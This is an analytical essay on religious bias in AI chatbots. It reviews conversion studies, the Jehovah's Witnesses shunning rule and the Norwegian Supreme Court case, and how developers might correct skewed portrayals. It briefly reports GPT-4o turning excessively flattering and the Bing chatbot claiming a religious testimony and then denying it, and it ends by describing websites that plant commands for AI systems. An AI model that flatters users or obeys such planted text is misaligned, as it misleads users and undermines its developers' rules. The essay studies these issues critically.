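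The ranking of religions can change a lot with the task. *With a Grain of SALT* (2024) compared how well different groups came out in debates and other kinds of text written by several small models. Atheists generally did best, and in one model Hindus did worst. Atheists were near the bottom in the conversion study two years later. The two studies used different models, but they also set different tasks. A model may write a strong speech for an atheist in a debate and still encourage an atheist who feels drawn to Sikhism. A claim that AI "favours" a religion therefore means little without a description of the task.

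Few researchers have worked on the subject. *Religious Bias in LLMs is Significantly Understudied* (Carty, Fulda and Reade, 2026) reviewed more than 12,000 papers about bias in language models. Baylor University puts the share that address religious bias at 0.2 per cent, which would be about two dozen papers. The share depends on which papers count, because many general tests of bias include some questions about religion alongside race and gender. All three reviewers also work in the field they consider neglected, but *When Personalization Becomes Bias* (2026), which tests whether models' financial advice changes with the customer's religion, also calls the research "scant and still emerging". Most of the findings it cites concern Christianity, Islam, Judaism and Hinduism.

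### Scientology, Ahmadiyya and newer models

The conversion study included Sunni and Shia Muslims, but its results for them cannot be applied to Ahmadis. The low score for "Ahmadi" in the Arabic stereotype test may mean only that the models had learned little about the word. When the interviewer from Sinai and Synapses asked about Scientology, Wingate said he hoped a model would explain it from the religion's own perspective and acknowledge that some people consider it a cult, but he did not report testing whether models do so.

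Adding Scientology and Ahmadiyya to the conversion study would be easy. With 16 affiliations and 240 possible conversions, each model would answer 58 more questions. Scientology would probably score poorly, because former members and other critics have written so much of the public text about it. But this is only a guess, since the amount of criticism did not predict the results for Latter-day Saints very well. For Ahmadis, researchers would have to decide how to treat an answer that warns a Sunni in Pakistan about the legal danger of converting. GPT 5.4 would presumably score that answer as discouraging, even if the model that gave it was not biased against the faith.

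Newer models have replaced many of those in the study, and Wingate told the interviewer that he had not yet rerun the consortium's test of how often models mention religion. A later and larger comparison, *Benchmark Chrétien de l'IA 2026* (Graham and Noble, 2026), graded 46 models for Évangile 21, a French-speaking evangelical network. It covered theological reliability, ethics, emotional attachment and knowledge of the Bible, and described pluralism as an unhelpful default for basic questions of theology. A model might raise its theology score by affirming the Trinity more firmly, which Jehovah's Witnesses would not consider an improvement because they reject that doctrine.

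## When is a negative answer accurate and when is it prejudice?

A chatbot that warns a would-be Jehovah's Witness about shunning discourages conversion, but the warning may be true. The scores in the conversion study measure only encouragement, so they can't separate a fair warning from a prejudiced one. To tell them apart, researchers would have to check whether the warning is correct and find out why the model gave it.

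### Rival explanations for a warning

If the model learned about Jehovah's Witnesses mostly from critics and former members, its harshness towards each faith should rise with the share of hostile text about that faith, and should differ between languages where that share differs. Mentioning the Witnesses by name should also be enough to produce hostility where it is irrelevant, for example in an answer about the hymns they sing.

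Alternatively, the model may be responding to the real hardships of membership. If so, it should give similar warnings about any group with similar rules, large or small, and soften them when the user's circumstances reduce the hardship. For a lifelong Witness who wants to leave, a promise of family support would remove much of the danger. But *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* found that adding such a promise to the question hardly changed how the religions compared, so family circumstances probably explain only part of the difference.

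The models' support for leaving also fits this explanation badly. Shunning means that people who leave can lose their families, so answers based only on that harm would be cautious about both joining and leaving. But the models supported leaving the Witnesses more readily than leaving the Catholic Church. Concern about harm could still explain this if the models treat life as a Witness as worse than losing one's family, but that claim goes much further than saying that shunning happens.

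The warnings could also come from post-training, if developers taught the model to alert users to harms such as isolation, coercion or medical risk. In that case, the model should be more cautious after post-training than before, and its warnings should be similar for a controlling partner or a political commune.

Negative answers seem to me most likely to come from a mixture of harm rules and training text. A harm rule might lead a model to warn people about isolation, while the training text determines which groups the model associates with isolation. But almost any result would fit this explanation unless researchers can estimate how much each cause contributes.

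### What the variance figures can decide

Israelsen and colleagues calculated how much of the variation in their scores each factor explained. Religion accounted for 30.2 per cent, because some religions did better than others on average across all the models. The model accounted for 14.8 per cent, because some models were more encouraging in general. Another 21.1 per cent came from interaction between the two, where particular models favoured particular religions, as Gemini 3.1 Pro favoured Buddhism. Everything else accounted for the remaining third or so.

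They add the two figures that involve the model, which total 35.9 per cent, and suppose that post-training plays a crucial role, because raw training text seems unlikely to produce such differences by itself. But only the interaction concerns unequal treatment. A model that is cautious about every conversion adds to the other figure, 14.8 per cent, without treating any faith worse than another. Companies also filter and weight their training text differently, which could contribute to the interaction.

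The interaction counts against the simplest account, in which all the models learn the same prejudices from the same web pages, because they would then rank the religions in much the same way. The 30.2 per cent is less informative, because hostile text, real drawbacks of membership and rules about harm that several companies share would each push all the models in the same direction. That shared effect matters most for Witnesses, whom all 20 models disfavoured. The figures also describe 14 affiliations together, and religion's share would probably be smaller without Witnesses.

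### The rule on shunning

Whether a warning about shunning is accurate depends on the facts, which are fairly well documented. On an older page of their website, Jehovah's Witnesses answered the question of whether they shun former members by writing that a baptised member who kept breaking the Bible's moral code without repenting "will be shunned or disfellowshipped". The question on the current page is how they "treat" former members. They now write that they do not socialise with someone removed from the congregation, but do not ignore the person completely and may offer a greeting at services. They have also replaced "disfellowshipped" with "removed".

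Part of this is a rule change, which the Governing Body announced on 15 March 2024. In August, The Watchtower's *Help for Those Who Are Removed From the Congregation* (2024) told members to use their conscience in deciding whether to greet a removed person or invite them to a meeting. Members still may not socialise with removed people, or greet anyone who leaves and actively works against the congregation. Elders also received gentler instructions for handling wrongdoing by baptised minors. Two elders now talk to the child and the parents first, and a committee meets only if the wrongdoing continues.

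According to the current page, normal family life continues when a removed person lives with a Witness spouse and young children. The page does not mention a removed adult daughter who lives in another town. According to the Supreme Court of Norway (2026), Witnesses may have contact with relatives like her only over necessary family matters, whether they were removed or resigned. Neither side in the case disputed that the threshold for such contact is fairly high.

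The penalties for breaking this rule are milder than many critics imply. Under the 2019 elders' handbook, a Witness who persistently socialises with a removed friend may face a committee, which can expel members. If the removed person is a relative, the Witness normally receives counselling and loses privileges in the congregation, and a committee meets only if the contact is persistently religious or the Witness keeps openly criticising the decision to remove the relative.

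Writers who otherwise disagree describe the basic rule on shunning in much the same way. *Jehovah's Witnesses and Shunning* (Introvigne, 2024) defends the practice and blames the campaigns against it on the anti-cult movement and states such as Russia, which has banned the Witnesses. But its account of the rule, including the exception for close family in the same home, largely matches the court's. A model that reports the rule is therefore not relying on hostile sources alone.

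There is less evidence about the effects of shunning. *Dark, Dark Places*, by Grendele, Flax and Bapir-Tardy, analyses the accounts of 21 people whom Witnesses had shunned. Its two main themes are the losses they suffered and how they rebuilt their sense of self, and it also discusses positive aspects such as regained autonomy. *Listening to the Voices of the Shunned*, by Eshun, Agyekum and Asamoah (2025), covers 19 former Witnesses in Ghana, recruited by snowball sampling, in which participants refer researchers to people they know. Neither study can show how many leavers suffer these effects. People who merely become inactive are not shunned, and Bitter Winter describes those who formally renounce the faith as the rarer group.

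### The Norwegian case

Norwegian judges examined these questions in detail in a dispute over state grants. Norway pays registered religious communities a grant for each member. Jehovah's Witnesses claimed it for 12,727 members in 2021, and shortly afterwards a former member wrote to the ministry about shunning. The regional governor refused the grant in January 2022 and cancelled the Witnesses' registration that December, on the grounds that shunning violated children's rights and members' right to leave.

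Oslo District Court upheld the decisions in March 2024, but the Court of Appeal overturned them a year later. The Supreme Court of Norway also ruled for the Witnesses on 29 April 2026. All five judges agreed that the State had not proved a violation of children's rights. They knew of only one expulsion of a minor, a 17-year-old, and had no details of it. They split three to two on the right to leave.

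The majority accepted that shunning can put clear psychological pressure on members to stay. But they thought the pressure was indirect, came from a religious teaching that people know about before baptism, and had to be balanced against the remaining members' right to choose their own company. They also had no systematic research showing that people stay because of shunning, and most of the witnesses who described its effects had left despite knowing the rule. I find this last point weak, since people who stay out of fear are the least likely to testify for the State. The Court of Appeal had found that some members stay for this reason.

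The dissenting judges stressed that Witnesses avoid former members because the organisation instructs them to. It can penalise those who don't, and it intends the person who left to feel the loss. In the dissenters' view, the State had to show only a real risk to the right to leave, not that anyone had been deterred. But the judge who wrote the dissent admitted considerable doubt about whether the pressure on adults was improper.

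In 2000 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held that the authorities could not rely only on what Jehovah's Witnesses taught and had to establish what effects those teachings had in practice. After inquiries across the country, a Berlin court concluded in 2005 that none of the State's claims had been proved.

These courts were deciding what a government may do to a religion. Someone considering baptism has to decide whether to join, and may reasonably want to hear about drawbacks that are legal, such as shunning. A chatbot can warn that person about shunning without contradicting the Norwegian judgment.

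### Five faults, from either side

An answer about shunning can be wrong or misleading in at least five ways. The invented examples below show that friendly answers can have the same faults as hostile ones.

| Fault | Hostile version | Flattering version |
|---|---|---|
| False statement | "Elders expel anyone who telephones a removed relative." | "Norway's Supreme Court found that shunning puts no pressure on members." |
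| Outdated statement | "Witnesses may not greet a removed person, even at a meeting." | "The latest Norwegian ruling for the Witnesses was unanimous." |
| Missing attribution | "More than 1 per cent of Witnesses are expelled every year." | "Removal is a loving arrangement." |
| Selective emphasis | Explains the limits on family contact but omits that inactive members are not shunned | Mentions the greeting at services but omits relatives who live elsewhere |
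| A minority's experience treated as typical | "People who leave lose their families." | "People who were removed are grateful for it." |

Several of these faults already appear in published accounts of the Norwegian ruling. The Supreme Court majority held that the conditions for refusing a grant under Norwegian law had not been met. That was enough to settle the case, and the majority made no finding that the government had violated religious freedom. Jehovah's Witnesses (2026) nevertheless reported that the court had found such a violation. The report also leaves out the three-to-two split, although the Supreme Court of Norway's short English summary, *Decisions to deny Jehovah's Witnesses state funding and registration were invalid* (2026), gives the dissent a full paragraph.

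Bitter Winter wrote that the court had "confirmed" that removal does not violate adults' or minors' rights. HRWF, a group that campaigns for religious freedom, wrote in the headline of *NORWAY* (2026) that the court had dismissed "all accusations". Both treat claims that were not proved as if they had been disproved. The majority expressly left open that shunning might violate a child's rights in an individual case.

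Outdated statements can stay online without anyone intending to mislead. News in English's *State wins over Jehovas Witness' complaint* reports the State's win in the District Court, and a chatbot that retrieved only that article would name the wrong winner. A passage on JWfacts, a critical website, gives the pre-2024 rule that Witnesses should not say "hello" to an expelled person, even in a Kingdom Hall.

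A source's attitude is a poor guide to whether it is up to date. Usato (2024), writing for another critical site, mocked the Governing Body but reported the new rule on the day of the announcement. Meanwhile, an online copy of the Jehovah's Witnesses' library contains both the old and new pages on shunning.

The claim about 1 per cent comes from JWfacts' *Removal, Disfellowshipping & Disassociation*. Applied to about nine million Witnesses, it would mean over 90,000 expulsions a year. It may be right, but a model should tell users that it comes from a critical site, just as it should tell them that "loving" is the organisation's own description of removal. In court, the Witnesses asked the judges to write "social distancing", which the State thought played down the consequences. The judges chose a Norwegian word for shunning, because the Witnesses' own texts use it and it conveys how serious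 the practice is. A model can therefore use the word and still be fair.

On their current page, Jehovah's Witnesses quote three people who were removed and later came back, all of them content. These three are no better a guide to the typical experience of removed people than the 21 in the British study, and probably a worse one, because the organisation chose them to illustrate its point.

GPT 5.4's warning to the Protestant who was drawn to the Witnesses does fairly well on this check. Most of it is true, although it scored low for encouragement. It mentions "shunning/disfellowshipping practices" and possible isolation for someone who later disagrees, which is accurate except that "disfellowshipping" is an old term. It also credits Witnesses with a strong community and serious Bible study. Its clearest fault is that it presents "information control" as a plain description without saying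 that the phrase comes from critics.

### Should a model treat every faith alike?

GPT 5.4 gave the same imaginary Protestant no information about what happens to people who leave Orthodox Christianity. One defence is that Orthodox churches have no general rule like the Witnesses', so adding a similar warning for balance would mislead the user. On this view, a model that describes all religions equally warmly fails a person who is about to join a demanding one. Israelsen and colleagues accept part of this argument. Some religions do not take converts, they note, so a model that discourages a would-be convert may be describing the religion accurately.

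Defenders of small religions reply that people judge these groups by standards they don't apply to large ones. Of the 724 communities registered in Norway in 2021, only Jehovah's Witnesses lost their registration and grant. Jehovah's Witnesses (2026) reported that Italy's government kept them out of its main funding scheme for more than 40 years while admitting 13 other non-Catholic groups. The European Court of Human Rights ruled unanimously in June 2026 that this was discrimination.

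The Norwegian majority cited an older European case in which parents in Macedonia complained that their adult children had joined a monastic order that forbade contact with them. The European court called it a private matter. Many people who condemn shunning would regard the monastery's rule as part of a religious vocation. But an Orthodox convert doesn't have to enter a monastery, while the rule on shunning applies to every baptised Witness.

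Being the only group to lose a grant does not prove a double standard either, as the Norwegian dissenters pointed out. To prove one, the Witnesses would have needed to find another community that shuns former members and has kept its grant. The Italian case is stronger evidence of unequal treatment because a court compared how groups were treated and found no adequate justification for the difference.

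I think a model can answer both sides by asking the same questions about each religion and letting the answers differ. It could ask what the religion requires of a convert, what happens to someone who leaves, and whether relatives have to keep away from that person. A would-be Orthodox Christian would then learn that there is no general rule requiring relatives to keep away, and a would-be Jehovah's Witness would learn about the limits on family contact. The choice of questions can still be unfair. Questions about leaving make Witnesses look bad, while questions about whether a church has supported wars would make them look very good, because they refuse military service.

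### Tests that could separate the explanations

Researchers could give a model a page of checked facts about Jehovah's Witnesses, including the rule on removed members and its exceptions, and have a user ask about joining. One version would use the group's real name, one would use an invented name, and one would use no name. If 60 of 100 answers discouraged joining with the real name, and 35 of 100 did in each of the other two versions, the name would account for 25 of the 60.

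Those 25 would not all be prejudice. The name might lead the model to mention true information that the page left out, such as that Witnesses refuse blood transfusions, so the researchers would have to check the extra warnings for the five faults. The model might also recognise the Witnesses without the name. Asking it to guess the group afterwards would show how often this happened.

Jehovah's Witnesses and the Old Order Amish both shun baptised members who leave, but outsiders tend to think of the Amish fondly. If a model warned people considering joining the Witnesses about shunning, but described it as a quaint custom to people considering joining the Amish, the facts about shunning could not explain the difference.

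Changing the group's name would not show whether a model's warnings reflect real harm to members or the model's rules about harm, because either would make it respond to the facts it is given. To separate the two, researchers need an open model they can test before and after post-training. If warnings about losing one's family became common only after post-training, and also appeared for an invented group and a political commune, the model's rules about harm would be the likely cause. If the earlier version already wrote accusingly about Jehovah's Witnesses but not about an invented group with the same practices, hostile text in the training data would be the better explanation.

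Researchers could also keep the name and change the facts. A model that responds to harms should drop its warning about relatives if the page states that Witnesses have lifted all limits on family contact. To test a real change, researchers could turn web search off and ask models trained on text from before and after March 2024 whether a Witness may greet a removed person at a meeting. If a newer model still answered no, it would probably be repeating decades of earlier writing by critics and Witnesses.

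## What would correct a skewed picture, and at what cost?

One newer page would correct a chatbot that gives the pre-2024 rule on greeting someone removed from a Jehovah's Witnesses congregation, but a chatbot that describes Scientology only as former members do needs a wider range of sources. Developers can change the text a model learns from, the documents it reads before answering, or the rules it follows when it answers, and each option requires someone to decide what a fair description is.

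### Changing the training text

Developers could start by publishing the mix of sources on each faith in their training data. Ceron and colleagues did something similar for politics by sampling the training text of open models, so a method exists. Publication alone would not change any answers, though, and people would argue about the labels, such as whether the books in Iran's anti-Bahá'í online libraries count as scholarship.

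A developer who dislikes the mix of sources can reweight it, but a modest change doesn't shift the model's descriptions much. In the worked example of pretraining, the model described the invented religion's leaders as "controlling" with a probability of 34 per cent. If the developer uses the scholars' text four times, its share rises from 10 to 31 per cent, but the probability of "controlling" falls only to 27 per cent, because former members still supply almost half the text.

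Filtering out hostile text would have a larger effect and do more damage. It would remove the testimony about The Family that Lord Justice Ward believed, along with the rumours. Even a clear falsehood is hard to filter. A program that deleted every page about Prince Dolgorukov's supposed memoirs would also delete the pages where historians explain that the memoirs are a forgery.

Adding scholarly reference works avoids these losses, and some are free. The World Religions and Spirituality Project, an online encyclopaedia that David Bromley founded, has long profiles in which scholars describe a group's history, beliefs, rituals and disputes. But r/exmormon users may write 29 million words of comments a year, and matching that would take 2,900 copies of a 10,000-word profile. In 2023 Niklas Muennighoff and others found that repeating a training corpus up to about four times works almost as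 well as adding new text, but that the benefit then fades. Most scholarly books are also in copyright, so developers would have to pay for them. If they bought only from scholars who share Barker's views, or only from those who share Kent's, they would add just one side of an academic dispute to the training data.

### The Stanford fact-checking study

With retrieval, developers can choose a model's sources without retraining it. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this can help. The study asked 15 models to predict the ratings of thousands of claims that PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, had already rated on a six-point scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire".

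The researchers scored the models with macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1. To score well on a label, a model must apply it to most of the claims that deserve it and to few that don't. All six labels count equally, so a model that always chooses the most common one scores very low.

Standard models that relied on memory scored between about 0.1 and 0.3. Models designed to reason step by step scored only 0.06 higher on average. Web search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50, but it lowered the scores of Google's Gemini models, which hardly ever cited a page. The researchers then built a database of 24,451 summaries of PolitiFact articles and gave each model the three, six or nine that most resembled the claim. With these summaries, GPT-4o reached 0.90, and scores across all the models rose by an average of 233 per cent.

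However, each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, and the summary for the right claim was among the top three 96 per cent of the time. A model could do well by finding that summary and copying its last few words. DeVerna and colleagues conclude that models can match good evidence to the correct label, but they would have to repeat the test without the verdicts to show this. The models they tested are also old now. When Stanford HAI tested six newer chatbots on same-day news, many answered more than 90 per cent of multiple-choice questions correctly, although multiple choice is an easier task.

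Some questions about religion would suit curated retrieval, in which a model draws on a collection of checked facts. A page in that collection could give the current rule on greeting Jehovah's Witnesses who have been removed from the congregation, with the rule's date. But somebody would have to maintain the page. Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* warns that such collections need constant updating and a way to handle conflicting evidence.

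Religion differs from fact-checking mainly because it has no equivalent of PolitiFact. In the Stanford study, one organisation supplied both the evidence and the correct answers. If the Witnesses' organisation supplied both for questions about Witnesses, a model could score 0.90 by agreeing with it, yet might fail a test written by the critics at JWfacts. The organisation and its critics would probably agree on what the written rule on shunning says, but no summary can settle whether the rule is loving or cruel.

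For now, religious groups often curate the collections of sources about themselves. The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints sees AI as a way to help members find answers in "designated, grounded, and approved Church sources". The independent B. H. Roberts Foundation runs LDSBot, a chatbot trained on information from the church. LDSBot's creator, Josh Coates, also a co-author of the conversion study, told KUER (2025) that it is busiest on Sundays, when people are preparing lessons and talks. Approved sources suit a Sunday school teacher, but someone deciding whether to join the church needs other sources too.

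Even a balanced collection of documents can produce a lopsided answer. The Stanford system chose documents whose wording resembled the claim, so a question about "disfellowshipping" would tend to bring up the Witnesses' older articles, and one about "mind control" would tend to bring up their critics' articles. A developer could require documents from several kinds of author for every question, but this would sometimes exclude the most relevant page.

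### Rules for editors and rules for models

For decades, editors have handled the word "cult" mostly by attributing it. Wikipedia's manual of style lists it among value-laden labels that are "best avoided unless widely used by reliable sources", in which case editors should still name who uses it. The Religion Stylebook, a guide for American journalists, also treats it as loaded.

Wikipedia's separate policy on self-published sources lets editors cite a religion's own publications for statements about itself, provided that these are not unduly self-serving, make no claims about other people and do not supply most of an article. Editors may not use anyone's self-published writing as a source about other living people, even if the writer is an expert. An editor could therefore cite the Witnesses' website for their teaching on blood, but not for why a particular person left, and could not cite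 an r/exjw post about a named elder. Under these rules, a group that no scholar or journalist has written about gets a very short article or none, but a chatbot still has to answer questions about it.

AI developers' published rules are more general. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI updated its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. It dropped most of its guidance on style but kept objectivity as one of the firmer rules, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026). Users may ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not choose one for them by guessing what they would like.

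In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes an example in which a user who has said "I'm a committed Democrat" asks about a Supreme Court decision. OpenAI approves an answer that gives the views of supporters and critics, and rejects one that silently adopts a Democratic slant. By the same reasoning, a Latter-day Saint who asks about the Mountain Meadows massacre should get the same account as anyone else. In its constitution, a similar document published in January 2026, Anthropic asks its Claude models to prefer neutral words to loaded ones, and "cult" is presumably loaded.

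Attribution can also mislead. If an answer says that Iranian officials accuse Bahá'ís of spying for Israel and that Bahá'ís deny it, both claims are correctly attributed, but an accusation without evidence looks like an open question. Attribution can also make a well-established finding look like an opinion. This would happen if a chatbot put "critics say" before the Australian Royal Commission's finding on unreported abuse among Jehovah's Witnesses.

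An earlier version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) also required models to comply with local censorship laws but to disclose in each answer what type of information they had left out and why. Under that rule, a user in Lahore who asked about Ahmadis would at least know that something was missing.

Trying to be neutral can lead a model to avoid the question. The Gospel Coalition, an American evangelical network, asked a version of Meta's Llama whether God exists. The network's *AI Christian Benchmark* reports that most of Llama's replies called the question deeply personal and came close to a refusal. A model that answered questions about Jehovah's Witnesses this way would offend nobody, but it would leave out their rule on shunning.

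Models do not always follow the rules their developers publish. *SpecEval* (2025) describes significant gaps between developers' rules and their models' behaviour. In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o excessively flattering, contrary to OpenAI's rules. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, OpenAI has acknowledged that its current models do not fully reflect the October 2026 version of its rules.

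### Latter-day Saint calls for accurate portrayal

Gerrit W. Gong, an apostle of the Latter-day Saint church, has campaigned for religions to help set the standard. Church News (2025) reported that he called for a "Faith Community AI Evaluation" in Istanbul in July 2025. In *Faith, Respect, and Moral Compass in an Age of Artificial Intelligence*, his address to a summit in Rome that October, Gong (2025) said the evaluation should not favour one religion over another, or belief over unbelief, and gave seven criteria for it.

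Two of Gong's criteria concern the source mix. A model should be "faith-faithful", which includes accurately reflecting a religion's self-descriptions and authorised sources. It should also be "resistant to deluge", distinguishing what a faith says from what others say about it, even when the others have written far more. The second criterion is sensible, because the size of r/exmormon is no reason to believe what its members write. But separating the two kinds of statement doesn't settle which is right when they conflict, for example over how the church has treated dissenters. Gong also asks for expert accuracy about history, and accurate history may contradict an authorised source.

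In a note to the speech, Gong writes that "in principle" individuals and groups should decide for themselves what counts as an accurate and respectful portrayal. He makes exceptions, such as for people who prey on children. A group accused of protecting abusers would probably deny that the exception applied to it, as the Witnesses' Australian organisation denied any cover-up. An outsider would then have to decide, so the group could not have the final say in the cases that matter most.

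Another criterion would have models follow the doctrine and values of a family's faith community when prompted to. Many parents would welcome this. But a 15-year-old Jehovah's Witness considering baptism could be using a chatbot with that setting on, and it might not tell them what happens to baptised members who later leave.

The four-university consortium behind the conversion study grew out of this campaign. *Do AI Models Omit Religion?* (Walker, 2026) reports that Gong announced the consortium in Rome and presented its first research in Athens in May 2026. CEFE-AI states in its slides that it is not a tool to "silence critics". It asks faith communities what AI gets wrong about them, but does not ask former members. It also suggests that AI could "amplify the good in religion", which is a different aim from describing religion accurately.

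The choice of standard affects what developers would change. Wingate and colleagues tested how often models mention religion. An answer about an affair with a co-worker scored 1 because it discussed only professional and emotional risks, while a long answer about happiness scored 5 because it referred to Buddhism. A developer could therefore raise a model's score by adding a stray sentence about Buddhism.

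The consortium's conversion study, *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith*, uses a standard that needs no approval from believers. A model passes if it is consistent, whether it questions every conversion or supports every one. This is fair to small faiths, but a model could also pass by telling everybody that religion is a personal decision.

### The Gospel Coalition's benchmark

For its 2025 benchmark, the Gospel Coalition had seven Christian scholars grade seven AI systems' answers to common Google searches, such as "Who is Jesus?" and "Is the Bible reliable?". A score of 65 or more out of 100 broadly meant agreement with the Nicene Creed, the fourth-century statement of belief that most churches accept, and 80 or more meant agreement with the Coalition's own founding documents and historic Protestant confessions.

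Graham's executive summary of *AI Christian Benchmark* gives average scores of 64 for DeepSeek R1 and Perplexity, 61 for Gemini, 59 for GPT-4o, 52 for Grok, 50 for Claude and 40 for Llama. The Gospel Coalition acknowledges that seven questions are few. It is less cautious in attributing the differences to the companies' later training, arguing that the systems learned from nearly the same text. But companies filter and weight their text differently, and Perplexity also searches the web.

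A standard meant to protect one religion from distortion can penalise a model for mentioning smaller ones. The graders marked systems down for presenting "all sides". Gemini gave Muslim, Jewish, atheist, Bahá'í and Druze answers alongside the Christian one, and the Coalition objected that this would not lead anyone towards Christianity. Jehovah's Witnesses and Latter-day Saints both reject the creed's account of the Trinity, so a model that answered "Who is Jesus?" as they would would probably get a poor mark.

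The Coalition says it does not want preferential treatment for any religion. It recommends that models answer questions about a tradition by giving its adherents' consensus, then offer other perspectives. That could work for "What do Bahá'ís believe about Jesus?". But "Who is Jesus?" does not name a religion, so the developer would have to choose whose consensus to use. The Coalition also found that every system could earn full marks if the user asked for an answer consistent with the Nicene Creed. So users who want a particular religion's view can already get it by asking, which OpenAI's rule on objectivity allows.

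### Who speaks for a faith?

Most Muslims hold that Ahmadis are not Muslims, so a model that relied on the consensus among Muslims would say the same, although Ahmadis consider themselves Muslims. Ahmadis also disagree among themselves. A smaller Lahore branch, which split off in 1914, regards Ghulam Ahmad as a reformer rather than a prophet. Some people practise Scientology outside the church, and some Jehovah's Witnesses still attend meetings but no longer believe. A review panel chosen by a religion's headquarters would be unlikely to include any of these people.

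Surveying the general public doesn't solve this. *Collective alignment* (2025) surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world about how OpenAI's models should behave, and the company changed some of its rules as a result. About nine million of the world's eight billion people are active Jehovah's Witnesses, so a random sample of 1,000 would include about one.

A religion could have a right of reply, but no power to remove documented criticism. Its members would check descriptions of their beliefs, send documents to correct errors about practice, and answer accusations in a statement that the model could cite. Roy Wallis gave the Church of Scientology much the same right in his 1976 book. Former members would need this right too, since an official answer may misdescribe them. This would be expensive, because two members and two former members for each of the roughly 4,000 organisations in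 Inform's files would make about 16,000 reviewers.

### Text written for models

Religious bodies can themselves publish text for models to learn from. The Gospel Coalition has announced plans for "generative engine optimization", arranging a website so that AI systems find and use it. It has more than 100 million words on over 99,000 pages, about as much as r/exmormon users may write in comments in three and a half years. It calls such collections "mission-critical" for better AI answers about Christianity and has asked for donations. It has not shown that the work changes any model's answers.

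The Latter-day Saint church spent years doing something similar for search engines. Religion News Service's *Bing has a testimony of the Book of Mormon!*, a 2023 column, describes the time and money the church spent keeping the top results for words such as "Mormon" positive or at least neutral. The column also reports a reader's conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which wrote that it had prayed about the Book of Mormon and felt the Spirit confirm it. In a later exchange, it denied having said it knew the book was true. The columnist suggested, half in jest, that the church's success in search explained the testimony. One conversation cannot show that, and the chatbot could instead have drawn on the many similar testimonies that believers have posted online.

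Jehovah's Witnesses, by contrast, have refused researchers permission to mine their website. No organised group of critics or former members appears to have published a plan like the Gospel Coalition's, though what critics and former members have already written can reach models without one.

Political propaganda offers a better-documented comparison. Networks of pro-Kremlin sites publish articles in bulk, and at least one now uses AI to produce more. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR worked with researchers from NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, to put 30 questions based on recent Chinese, Iranian and Russian falsehoods to popular chatbots and search engines. The chatbots did surprisingly well. But NewsGuard had already checked those stories, and claims about small religions rarely get checked that way.

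Some websites also contain commands for AI systems, such as to include a particular link in the answer. In its 2025 rules, OpenAI told models to treat such text as information and not to obey it. This doesn't protect against ordinary persuasive articles, which contain no commands. The incentive to write them is probably strongest when a group has little coverage, because a few dozen new pages, from the group or from one determined critic, could make up most of what a model finds about it.
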